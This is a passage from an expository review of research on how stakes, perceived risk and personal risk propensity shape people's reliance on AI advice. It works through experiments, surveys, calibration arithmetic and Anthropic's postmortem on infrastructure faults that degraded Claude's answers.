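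Extra effort doesn't always help either. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Every right answer earned 50 cents, and in some rounds every wrong answer cost 80 cents. In those rounds, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they got no better overall at telling good advice from bad. They had little basis for judging it, because people do hardly better than chance at this task and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

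In a smaller experiment, higher stakes made over-reliance worse. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a bone disease in fictional creatures, both invented for the study, with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 X-rays. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but only by being more accurate. The second group took longer over their decisions with the AI, yet made more errors on the cases the AI got wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the typical participant in this group kept their answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

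The bonus rules make the result more surprising. Someone who always followed the AI would have been 70% accurate, earning about £1 under the low-stakes rules and nothing under the high-stakes rules. The high-stakes group therefore had more reason to question the AI. Johnson suggests that people who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure, perhaps because doing so spreads the responsibility.

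*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people relied less on AI advice when money was at stake. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about tiny details in films and could always say "I don't know". The researchers picked details that the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people with no money at stake, and they got 16% right instead of 11%.

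Most of the over-reliance remained. With money at stake, people who could consult the AI said "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had no AI. The advice was so bad that any drop in its use counted as an improvement, so Marcoccia and colleagues could not tell whether the stakes had made people better at recognising bad advice or just more reluctant to ask for any, which would have been under-reliance if the AI had been good.

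Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Pass*, kept the stakes the same and varied the AI. Participants decided whether to bet that their team would win a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. One group had a highly reliable AI, another had a less reliable one and a third had none. With the more reliable AI, people made more accurate decisions and more often followed its advice to pass. But they were no more likely to follow its advice to bet, and their general readiness to bet hardly changed. (The paper uses "reliance" only for following advice not to act, and "compliance" for following advice to act.)

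A more accurate AI therefore did not lead people to gamble more. The payoffs rewarded betting, so many participants may have been inclined to bet anyway. If so, advice to pass could have changed more decisions than advice to bet. Elder and colleagues gave each person only one level of reliability, so their experiment didn't test how people react when a reliable AI becomes less reliable.

### Stakes set by the experimenter and risk seen by the participant

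One possible reason for the mixed results is that raising the stakes doesn't always raise perceived risk, which only the participants can report. In Johnson's experiment, the typical participant gave the task the top rating for importance in both groups. The story about a deadly disease may have had no effect, or the scale may have hidden the effect because ratings were already at the maximum. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, treat perceived risk and the propensity to take risks as separate elements that may each affect trust. An experiment that only changes the size of a fine doesn't measure either of them.

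Researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin measured perceived risk in a virtual-reality experiment with 65 people. To repair equipment on an imaginary planet, participants had to walk across a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. If they misjudged the planet's atmosphere and protected the ramp wrongly, it could break under them. One group had an automated aid that fully diagnosed the atmosphere, and they could check its diagnosis against the instrument readings. The other group's aid only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to look up the rest.

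People rated the high ramp as riskier. Those with the full diagnosis checked more readings there, but trust ratings were about the same at both heights. This fits Mayer and colleagues' model better than Ebinger's result does, since people became more careful as the risk grew even though their trust stayed about the same. Height was also a cleaner manipulation than the rainy drive, because the aid never made a mistake at either height and the researchers balanced the order of the two conditions.

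Perceived risk fell during the experiment, especially at 70 metres, although the ramp's height did not change. People with the full diagnosis also checked less over time, mostly at the low height. Similarly, a clerk who has handled large invoices for a year may see less danger in them than she did in her first week, even if a mistake would cost just as much.

Warnings can change perceived risk too. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports an experiment on automated driving in which participants read different information about the risks before encountering a vehicle that either made errors or did not. Those who read that the risk was high trusted the vehicle less than those who read that it was low or read nothing about it. Perceived risk rose much more with errors among people who had read nothing than among those warned of high risk. The warning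 may have prepared people for errors. But the warned group also saw slightly more risk when the vehicle made no errors, so their ratings had less room to rise.

### When trust predicts what people do

Stakes may also affect how closely behaviour follows trust. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system monitored for problems. Everyone used a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable one. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others. Half the participants, the high-risk group, believed they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they did badly.

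False alarms made people less willing to respond when the alarm sounded, and missed problems made them less willing to carry on as normal when it was silent. Chancey and colleagues then tested whether trust explained these changes, by checking whether errors went with lower trust and lower trust went with the change in behaviour. Aspects of trust linked false alarms to behaviour only in the high-risk group. Chancey (2016) reports in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment, that missed problems did not affect behaviour through trust.

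A person can follow a system she distrusts just to get through the task if errors have no penalty. That might help explain why behaviour so often didn't match trust in the Dalhousie experiments, where errors had none. It can't be a general rule, though, because trust ratings didn't predict the extra checking on the high ramp. Chancey and colleagues also varied the alarms and the stakes but didn't vary trust directly, so something else, such as attention, could have affected both trust and behaviour.

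*AI-enabled investment advice* (Chua, Pal and Banerjee, 2023) found a similar pattern among 368 people with stock market experience. An imaginary AI advised them to buy either a blue-chip stock, from a large and stable company, or a penny stock, whose price can swing wildly. A favourable attitude to AI in general seemed to be enough to make people willing to take the advice on the blue-chip stock, but not on the penny stock. The study measured what people said they would do with imaginary investments, which is weaker evidence than what people do when they pay real fines.

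### When extra checking is worth it

Checking more when the stakes are high can be good calibration or under-reliance, depending on what the check costs and what it is likely to save. Suppose the clerk spends £4 worth of time on each check and always finds the mistake if there is one. Leaving the AI's mark unchecked then costs, on average,

(1 − accuracy) × loss from a mistake.

In this example, an employee can check an AI's marks on invoices, and each check costs £4. If the AI is 90% accurate and a mistake loses £20, the expected loss is £2, so a risk-neutral employer would want her to accept the mark without checking it. If a mistake loses £200, the expected loss is £20 and she should check, even though her trust in the AI has not fallen and should not have. If she also checks the invoices where a mistake loses only £20, she spends £4 to save £2, which is under-reliance. But if the AI's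 accuracy falls to 70%, the expected loss on those invoices rises to £6, and checking them becomes worthwhile.

A clerk who checks the AI's answers can correct the mistakes she finds and keep all of its right answers. If she ignores the AI and works alone, she avoids its mistakes but makes her own, so if the AI is more accurate than she is, larger invoices give her no reason to ignore it.

By this standard, the extra watching in Ebinger's high-risk drive was probably sensible. The drivers missed a few minutes of video, but watching might have prevented a crash after a swerve. The extra takeovers are harder to judge, because they were an improvement only if the drivers could handle heavy rain better than the automation, and the researchers did not report how safely anyone drove. On the high ramp, the aid was always right, so every check was unnecessary. But the participants didn't know that,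 and the researchers had told them always to verify its diagnosis, so it would be unfair to call their caution under-reliance.

Checking also gives the clerk feedback on the AI's accuracy, which matters if that accuracy may change. If she checks every £200 invoice but only one in ten £20 invoices, and judges the two kinds separately, she must process about ten times as many small invoices as large ones before she notices the same fall in accuracy.

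## Experiments that measure each person's risk propensity

Fines and high ramps change the danger for everyone in a group. To find out whether cautious and bold people treat the same AI differently, researchers also have to measure each person's risk propensity. Several experiments do this, but nobody seems to have published one that also changes the AI's accuracy partway through and reports whether cautious people respond differently. So there still seems to be no test of the prediction that risk-tolerant people are slow to stop relying on an AI that gets worse, and that cautious people are slow to return to one that improves.

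A few studies come close. The automated-driving experiment with risk warnings measured how much danger people saw in a vehicle that made errors, but it treated perceived risk as a result of the errors, not as a lasting difference between people. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants, including a chess study in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered within the next ten trials. Liu compared this loss with people's ability, calibration and reliance, but not with their attitude to risk.

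Adding a risk questionnaire to such a study would not be enough, because the usual ways of scoring people's responses can favour the cautious. Liu's score is

1 − average shortfall from earlier performance,

where the shortfall is a fraction of what the same person achieved before the AI got worse. Suppose a cautious clerk ignores the AI and gets 60% of invoices right throughout. She has no shortfall, so she scores 100%. Her bolder colleague follows the AI, gets 90% right at first and 70% after the drop, and scores 78%. The cautious clerk looks more resilient, although her colleague did better the whole time. Liu recognises the problem and recommends reporting how much people gain from correct advice as well. In the data on judgements about art, people who held up better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

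### Questionnaires and lotteries

Researchers measure risk propensity either by asking people about themselves or by watching them gamble. On the Risk Propensity Scale, people rate their agreement with general statements, such as "Safety first", from 1 to 9. On the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, they say how likely they would be to do specific things, such as "Bungee jumping off a tall bridge". DOSPERT has separate scores for ethical, financial, health, recreational and social risks, because someone who takes physical risks may be careful with money. A companion version asks how risky each activity seems, so researchers who use both can test Weber's claim that people differ more in the risk they see than in their willingness to take it.

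The best-known lottery measure comes from the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. People make ten choices between a safer gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Some of the choices look like this:

| Chance of the higher prize | Average payout, safer gamble | Average payout, riskier gamble | Risk-neutral person | Person with square-root utility |
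|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | safer | safer |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | safer | safer |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | riskier | safer |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | riskier | safer |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | riskier | riskier |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | riskier | riskier |

A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier gamble when the chance of the higher payoff reaches 45%, and the person with square-root utility switches at 63%. This switching point is a kind of reliance threshold.

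Haduong and Smith gave both kinds of measure to the people who judged hotel reviews in their experiment on fines. Before the task, participants answered ten questions from a personality inventory, including "I seek danger" and "I enjoy being reckless". Afterward, they made the Holt-Laury lottery choices for a bonus of up to $3.85. 65% of participants were risk-loving according to the questionnaire, but 70% were risk-averse according to their lottery choices, so at least 35% were risk-loving on the questionnaire and risk-averse in the lottery.

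The two measures could put everyone in exactly the same order and still give 35% of people opposite labels, if they drew the line between "averse" and "loving" in different places. So these percentages don't show that the measures rank people differently. Renato Frey and colleagues published better evidence in 2017, after giving 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults. People's answers to different questionnaires agreed fairly well. Their choices in lotteries and other behavioural tasks agreed poorly with the questionnaires and with each other, and were less stable than their questionnaire answers when some participants repeated the measures about six months later.

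The content of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Only one of the ten items that Haduong and Smith used mentions money, and the rest are mostly about danger and adventure. A person who dislikes physical danger can still enjoy a small bet. The lottery is closer to the choice of whether to trust an AI with a 50-cent bonus, but it is a noisier measure.

Measurement noise makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose people's true risk propensity correlates at 0.3 with how long they keep using a failing AI. A study with a perfect measure of risk propensity would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. If the measure correlates at only 0.5 with true propensity, the observable correlation shrinks to 0.15, and the study would need about 350 people.

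### Trust ratings over 100 trials

The study that tracked trust most closely while also measuring risk propensity comes from the University of Michigan. Researchers had 130 people do a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector that was right on 62% to 70% of trials. Participants first filled in a long survey of personal characteristics, including risk propensity, then completed 100 trials and rated their trust in the detector after each one.

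The researchers compared each person's ratings with Guo and Yang's version of Beta-Bernoulli updating, in which successes and failures can have different weights. The model's prediction for a person's trust is

(a + s × successes) / (a + s × successes + b + f × failures).

Here a and b describe the person's trust before the first trial, and s and f are the weights of a success and a failure. If all four are 1, this is ordinary Beta-Bernoulli updating with a uniform prior. The ratio of s to f determines where trust ends up. With a detector that is right 70% of the time, someone who weights both outcomes equally ends up with a trust of about 70%. If failures count twice as much as successes, trust ends up at about 54%, and if they count half as much, at about 82%. The larger the weights are relative to a and b, the faster trust reaches that level.

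The ratings fell into three patterns. The researchers called the largest group (91 people) Bayesian decision makers, because their trust changed much as the model predicts. These people didn't necessarily judge the detector's accuracy correctly, since someone who gives failures double weight can fit the model perfectly. Another 25 people were disbelievers, whose trust stayed low. The remaining 14 were oscillators, whose trust swung up and down more than the model can explain.

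Average risk propensity was 4.20 out of 9 among the Bayesian decision makers, 4.15 among the disbelievers and 4.83 among the oscillators, but the differences were not statistically significant. Seven other characteristics did differ between the groups. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less benefit from the technology, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted and to report more positive feelings.

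The experiment had too few participants to rule out an effect of risk propensity on how trust develops. With only 14 oscillators to compare with 91 Bayesian decision makers, it had about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. An 80% chance would have required about 340 participants, assuming the same mix of groups.

The oscillators scored 0.63 points higher on average than the Bayesian decision makers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, that gap is half a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with anything from no gap to a gap of about one standard deviation. The comparison with the 25 disbelievers is more informative because, on the same assumption, it makes a difference of much more than half a standard deviation unlikely in either direction.

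Expected utility theory also gives little reason to expect a difference in ratings, because attitude to risk affects a person's reliance threshold, not her estimate of the detector's accuracy. Sitkin and Pablo's account does predict a difference, because they thought propensity also affects how much risk people see. The Michigan result is weak evidence against their account and is barely relevant to the prediction about thresholds. The detector's accuracy never changed, so the experiment can't show who would have noticed a change.

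The researchers also built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's characteristics, that predicted which group someone belonged to with 70% accuracy. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" every time would have been just as accurate in this sample, because 91 of the 130 people (70%) were in that group. The accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't show that the tree would help find people whose trust is likely to be misplaced.

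### Cautious people and correct advice

The clearest reported link between risk attitude and the use of an AI's advice comes from the hotel-review experiment. Haduong and Smith counted how often participants switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Risk-averse people switched less often, and so under-relied on the AI more, whether the researchers measured risk attitude with a questionnaire or a lottery. If each measure divided people into two groups, as seems likely from the sizes of the standard errors, the estimates correspond to a switching rate about 28% lower by the questionnaire and 32% lower by the lottery.

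When a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, risk-averse people seemed slightly more likely to keep their answer, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. If both tendencies are real, cautious people are less willing to change their minds but no better at telling good advice from bad. That would also fit the lack of a clear link between risk attitude and overall accuracy. The AI was right on exactly half of the reviews, so a general reluctance to switch would have prevented about as many right answers as it preserved.

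The size of the effect, and even its direction, is doubtful for two reasons. First, each participant judged eight reviews under each kind of pressure, and the AI was right on four of them. People working alone were right about half the time, so each person's rate of correction is typically based on about two reviews. Second, the researchers analysed the logarithms of these rates. Many people must have had a rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so the estimates depend on how the researchers handled zeros.

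In the same analysis, people who said they trusted the AI adviser more were much less likely to take its correct advice and more likely to resist its wrong advice. This is even stranger, because greater trust should make people switch to the adviser's answer more often in both cases. A trust scale scored backwards would produce this pattern. Nothing shows that the trust scale or the risk measures were scored backwards, but if the risk measures were, the risk-averse people switched more. A table in the paper also gives identical accuracy figures for all three groups of participants, although the text says that one group did significantly better than the others. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone builds on the finding.

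### What people prefer and what they do

Risk attitude may affect which AI people say they want without affecting how they use it. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) asked 216 people in Britain to diagnose heart disease from patients' details and to judge from match statistics whether the home football team had won. An AI gave advice whenever it disagreed with a participant's first answer. Each correct final answer earned 20 pence. Participants didn't know how accurate the AI was and received no feedback between tasks.

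Half the participants could choose whether a human expert, an algorithm or a combination of the two would select the information that the AI used, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. They chose the expert 32% of the time, the algorithm 20% and the combination 48%. The researchers measured willingness to take risks with a self-rating and a set of preference questions. A one-unit rise in this measure multiplied the odds of choosing the algorithm over the expert by about five, and the odds of choosing the combination over the expert by about four. But this was an exploratory analysis of 109 people with 13 predictors, so the true effect could be much smaller.

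The same one-unit rise was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in how often people switched to the AI's answer. This effect was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 13. Loss aversion, which the researchers measured with a lottery task, had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. People switched in 45% of disagreements, although the AI was right in 62% of them. Under-reliance was therefore common, but the experiment provides no good evidence that cautious people were more prone to it.

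*Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019), a doctoral dissertation, found a similar split between attitudes and behaviour. It studied how people used automation in a medical screening task and gave them questionnaires, including DOSPERT, on trust, personality and the desire for control. The characteristics these measured predicted how much people said they trusted automation but did not significantly predict whether they used it.

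Other traits do seem to affect behaviour. In *Trust in the machine* (Ferraz, Houf and colleagues, 2025), people repeatedly chose between making a decision themselves and delegating it to an algorithm. The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which a player tries several options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines, and learns which pays best. Age, extraversion, neuroticism, general trust in others and the belief that one controls one's own life consistently affected delegation. The abstract lists no measure of risk attitude, so we can't use the experiment to estimate the direction or size of risk attitude's effect on delegation.

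The bandit task would suit a direct test because, as Ferraz and colleagues report, the algorithm became more accurate when people delegated more. If cautious people delegate less, they will see a worse algorithm, and their caution will seem justified. A researcher would have to fix the algorithm's accuracy in advance to tell whether low delegation caused poor performance or poor performance caused low delegation. Women also reacted more strongly than men to the algorithm's errors, so groups can differ in how they respond to errors as well as in how much they delegate overall.

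### Threatening people with a loss

The best-known experiments on loss aversion don't fill the gap, because they vary how people see their pay and don't measure anyone's attitude. For *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, researchers at Ostfalia University in Germany had 200 students earn money in a tedious coding task and then choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make an investment for them. Half the students had €5 in their hands and could lose €3 of it, with a 30% chance of a loss if they chose the algorithm and 40% if they chose the expert. The other half had €2 and could gain €3, with a 70% chance of success with the algorithm and 60% with the expert.

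Everyone ended up with either €2 or €5, and the algorithm gave better odds than the human expert, by the same amount in both groups. The researchers expected the threat of a loss to make people more likely to choose the algorithm. Instead, 23% chose the human expert when they could lose money, compared with 9% when they could gain it. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 points.

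Loss aversion in the strict sense can't explain this. Choosing either adviser risked the same €3 loss, but the loss was less likely with the algorithm, so more loss-averse people should favor the algorithm more. The researchers suggest that a possible loss makes the decision feel more serious, and that people turn to humans for serious decisions.

In the experiments described earlier, Bockstedt and Buckman found that the threat of a loss made people less inclined to choose the human. They found this effect with tasks of differing complexity and payments of different sizes, and they attribute it to greater awareness of the situation.

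The two results may be compatible, because the threat moved choices towards an even split in both cases. Without the threat, Bockstedt and Buckman's participants preferred the human, while the Ostfalia students preferred the algorithm. Perhaps the threat makes people reconsider whichever option they would otherwise have picked, but neither team tested this.

### Which option was the gamble

A cautious person should demand more accuracy from an AI when relying on it is the riskier choice, and less when it is the safer one. Experiments could therefore reach opposite results because they offered different alternatives, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. In the hotel-review task and in Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, the payoffs were the same whether participants kept their own answer or took the AI's. The Ostfalia students chose between two gambles with the same prizes. Attitude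 to risk should not have affected participants' choices in any of the three.

The measured effects also conflict less than they first appear to. Risk-averse people followed correct advice about hotel reviews less often, and the estimate from Kornowicz and Thommes, though very uncertain, is in the same direction, with risk-takers switching more. *Does the propensity to take risks influence human interactions with autonomous systems?* (2020) reports the opposite, but it used an online questionnaire with no task, in which people who avoided risks said they trusted autonomous systems more.

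If cautious people really do switch less even when the payoffs are equal, they may see a risk in switching that doesn't come from the payoffs. Participants in both advice experiments had to judge an AI whose accuracy they didn't know. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might keep her own answer because it feels more familiar, even if she knows no more about her own accuracy than about the AI's. Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion, and a lottery with stated odds, such as Holt and Laury's, doesn't measure it. Ambiguity aversion could matter more when the AI's accuracy changes, because every change makes the odds less certain.

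Adding a sure payment would let ordinary risk aversion affect people's choices in these experiments. In the football task, the AI was right in 69% of the cases where it disagreed with a participant. Suppose people knew this and could either take the AI's answer, which pays 20 pence if it is right, or accept 13 pence for certain. A risk-neutral person should take the AI's answer if its chance of being right is above 65%, so she should take it here. A more cautious person with square-root utility would need a chance of about 81%, so she should take the 13 pence. If the researchers then raised the AI's accuracy to 90% without telling participants, they could count how many cases each person needed to see before taking its answers.

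### Separating risk propensity from a trusting nature

A direct test would also have to measure trust propensity, because a trusting person may keep relying on a failing AI for reasons unrelated to risk. Biswas and colleagues found that people's initial estimates of the AI's accuracy were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point of trust propensity on a five-point scale. The difference was still 7.3 points when the researchers controlled for people's knowledge of AI and how much they liked effortful thought.

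A long enough period of steady accuracy would remove most of this difference. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gap of 8.4 points between two people's starting estimates shrinks to about 2 points after 14 cases and to less than 0.05 points after 50. Under Beta-Bernoulli updating, if both people treat their starting belief as worth ten past cases, the gap is still about 1.4 points after 50 cases. If the AI's accuracy changes only after such a period, initial trust should have little influence on when people respond to the change, provided that everyone sees the outcome of every case. If people see outcomes only when they use the AI, those with low initial trust may never see enough of its successes to catch up.

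The timing of the risk measure also matters. Haduong and Smith's participants played the lottery after working with the AI, though they had received no feedback on their answers since the practice reviews. In an experiment where people watch an AI fail and lose money as a result, the losses could make them more cautious, as Sitkin and Pablo's account suggests. A researcher who measured risk propensity only afterwards might then wrongly conclude that cautious people lose more from a failing AI.

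## Surveys and records of everyday use

The experiments on risk propensity involved at most a few hundred people, mostly doing short tasks. Surveys can reach thousands, and a few cover both willingness to take risks and AI, but the accuracy of the AI in question is rarely known. AI companies and researchers who test models have better information on accuracy, including how it changes in everyday use, but they usually know nothing about users' attitudes to risk.

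### Willingness to take risks and trust in AI

In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) surveyed 289 people in China and 288 in the United States. Participants answered the financial and social questions from DOSPERT, which ask how likely they would be to take specific risks. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how trustworthy they found "disembodied" AI, such as chatbots, and "embodied" AI, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

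In both countries, people who were more willing to take financial risks trusted disembodied AI more. The coefficients, 0.31 in the American sample and 0.05 in the Chinese one, seem to be on different scales, since a later analysis of 146 of the Chinese participants gave 0.21. That analysis controlled for how often people used AI, so heavier use does not seem to explain the link.

The 2020 questionnaire described earlier had the opposite result: people who avoided risks trusted autonomous systems more. A general question about trust doesn't specify an alternative to the AI, so cautious people may have pictured the AI as the safer choice in one survey and the riskier choice in the other.

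Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how often other people had deceived them and how much it had affected them. According to Sitkin and Pablo, bad outcomes should make people more cautious. Chinese participants with more experience of deception were less willing to take risks, but Americans with more experience of it were not. The researchers tested whether lower willingness to take risks explained why deceived people trusted AI less, and concluded that it did not in either country.

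The Chinese result is less clear. The confidence intervals just excluded zero, which met the researchers' criterion for an effect, but the p-values were 0.17 and 0.11. When they measured trust in AI with a longer questionnaire, they did report an effect through risk propensity in the Chinese sample. The effect was tiny in every version, about a hundredth of a point of trust for each point on the deception scale.

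The main trust ratings were crude, with only one question for each kind of AI. The examples in the instructions were also confusing, because they listed smart speakers as embodied AI but Tmall Genie, Alibaba's smart speaker, as disembodied AI.

A bigger problem is that the American measure of trust propensity had a reliability of 0.26. Reliability here means how well the answers to a scale's questions agree with each other, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Reliability this low would make any true correlation between trust propensity and trust in AI look about half as large, so the lack of a clear link in the American sample is weak evidence that none exists. Controlling for this measure also doesn't remove most of the real differences in trust propensity, so Americans who take financial risks may trust AI more partly because they are more trusting in general.

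People's caution may also depend on the kind of AI. For *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 406 people about adopting autonomous vehicles, which the researchers classed as high-risk, and recommendation algorithms, classed as low-risk. Respondents leaned towards caution overall, but socioeconomic groups differed in how much they avoided or sought risk in the two cases. Concerns about the vehicles centred on a few issues, while those about the algorithms were more scattered. A general risk-propensity score may therefore be a poor predictor of how someone will treat a particular AI.

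### Support for AI when its effects are uncertain

Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, describes a survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. (This is the source of the 11% gap in Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), which reports it as women being 11% "more likely" to see the risks as greater. It is really a difference between average ratings, and both averages are slightly below the midpoint.)

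Borwein and colleagues attribute the gap between men and women in perceived AI risk to women's greater aversion to risk and their greater exposure to harm from AI, such as losing a job to it. They measured risk aversion by asking people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. More women than men chose the guaranteed money. Men and women who preferred the gamble saw about the same amount of risk in AI, and a clear gap appeared only among those who chose the guaranteed money.

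A single choice of this kind sorts people into only two groups. The gamble pays $1,000 on average, so anyone even slightly risk-averse should take the sure payment. Someone who values the gamble at $990 gets the same label as the person with square-root utility, who values it at $500. If risk-averse women are more strongly averse than risk-averse men, the gap within that group could still come from risk aversion, and this question could not detect it.

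The researchers also ran an experiment in which people read about a company considering generative AI. The stated chance that the AI would create more jobs than it destroyed ranged from 30% to 100%. At 30%, support for adopting it averaged 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men. At 100%, the difference disappeared.

Risk aversion would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how much people stand to lose. Suppose two risk-neutral workers would each gain one unit if jobs grow, but if jobs disappear, the first would lose one unit and the second three. By the reliance threshold formula, the first should support the AI when the chance of job growth is above 50%, and the second only when it is above 75%. They would therefore disagree at 60% and agree at 100%. The experiment shows that stated odds affect men's and women's support differently, but not whether the cause is risk aversion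 or a difference in potential losses.

These odds also concerned the AI's effect on jobs, not the accuracy of its answers. A woman who opposes her company's plan may still follow the AI's advice more readily, once she is using it, than a man who supports the plan.

### Trusting AI while seeing its risks

Mayer and colleagues' model weighs trust against perceived risk. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Risk Reduction* that the two can rise together, so people who trust AI may still see danger in it. They call this "vigilant trust". Their data come from face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults across China between October 2024 and February 2025.

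Ding and colleagues found that people with a stronger "trusting stance", a general readiness to trust automated technology, expected more benefits from AI but also more risks. People who thought automated systems were well-meaning saw less risk. Those who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI in their lives, even after the researchers allowed for how much benefit those people expected. Ding and colleagues suggest that a trusting stance makes people pay more attention to AI and so notice both its good and bad sides.

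Perceived risk was weakly linked to trusting stance (coefficient 0.07) and acceptance (0.06), compared with 0.30 for the link between perceived benefits and acceptance. Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer gives them. Because agreeing meant more trust on some questions and more risk on others, this tendency alone could make trust and perceived risk rise together slightly. Ding and colleagues also excluded 36% of the respondents for answering "do not know" to key questions, and these people may well have been less familiar with AI or less sure about it.

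The kind of risk also matters. The interviewers asked about job losses, privacy, bias and wider ethical problems. Refusing to use a chatbot does not protect a person's job from AI, so even a very cautious person who fears for her job may have no reason to use AI less. Refusing does avoid the risks that come with using AI. This may be why *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 papers, found that perceived risk made people less willing to accept AI. A patient who turns down an AI diagnosis avoids the AI's mistakes, though she may face a doctor's mistakes instead.

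### Why use and general trust do not show calibration

The same survey results can reflect under-reliance or over-reliance on an AI, depending on how accurate it is. Suppose surveys at two companies both find that 80% of invoice clerks use the AI and that clerks give it an average trust rating of 4 out of 5. Clerks at both companies are 80% accurate when they work alone, but the AI is 90% accurate at the first company and 70% accurate at the second. Clerks who avoid the AI under-rely on it at the first company but are right to avoid it at the second, where those who follow it without checking over-rely on it.

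Even if a survey included the AI's accuracy, it would not show whether people trust the AI the right amount, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. An average of 4 can also include people who trust the AI far too much and others who trust it far too little. Frequency of use doesn't show how much people trust the AI either, since a clerk who uses it on every invoice might check all its answers or none. Questions about "AI" or "chatbots" in general are even harder to interpret, because these terms cover many systems that differ in accuracy.

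Willingness to use an AI also depends on what it is for. On average, Ding and colleagues' respondents rated their acceptance of household robots at 5.66 out of 7 and of virtual companions at 3.96. They may simply have wanted help with cleaning more than a virtual companion.

Repeated surveys of trust can't show on their own whether people adjusted well as models changed. If trust rose over a year in which models improved, it might have risen by the right amount, too much or too little. To tell, a researcher would need to know how accurate the models were on the tasks people gave them, and when that accuracy changed.

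### How a model's accuracy changes in use

In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an unusually detailed account of one such change. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse. The company said it had not deliberately lowered quality to cope with demand.

| Fault | When it began | What happened | When Anthropic began fixing it |
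|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Some answers from the Sonnet 4 model got worse | 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A bug in the software that prepares the model for its chips | Late August | The model sometimes missed the most likely next word | 4 September |

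The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some users were affected much more than others, because once the wrong server had handled someone's request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too.

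Anthropic did not publish how much accuracy fell, but suppose Sonnet 4 was right 90% of the time normally and 70% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, average accuracy would fall only to 89.8%. Even with 16% affected, it would fall only to 86.8%, and someone who knew the normal rate would need about 740 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A user whose requests all went to the wrong servers would need only about 24. That user could correctly report that the model had become much worse while a colleague correctly reported no change.

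Users sent contradictory reports, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. *Model output quality* (2025), a post on Anthropic's status page, records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. During those weeks, users had to rely largely on their own experience, and those newly affected by the faults had mostly used the model when it was working properly.

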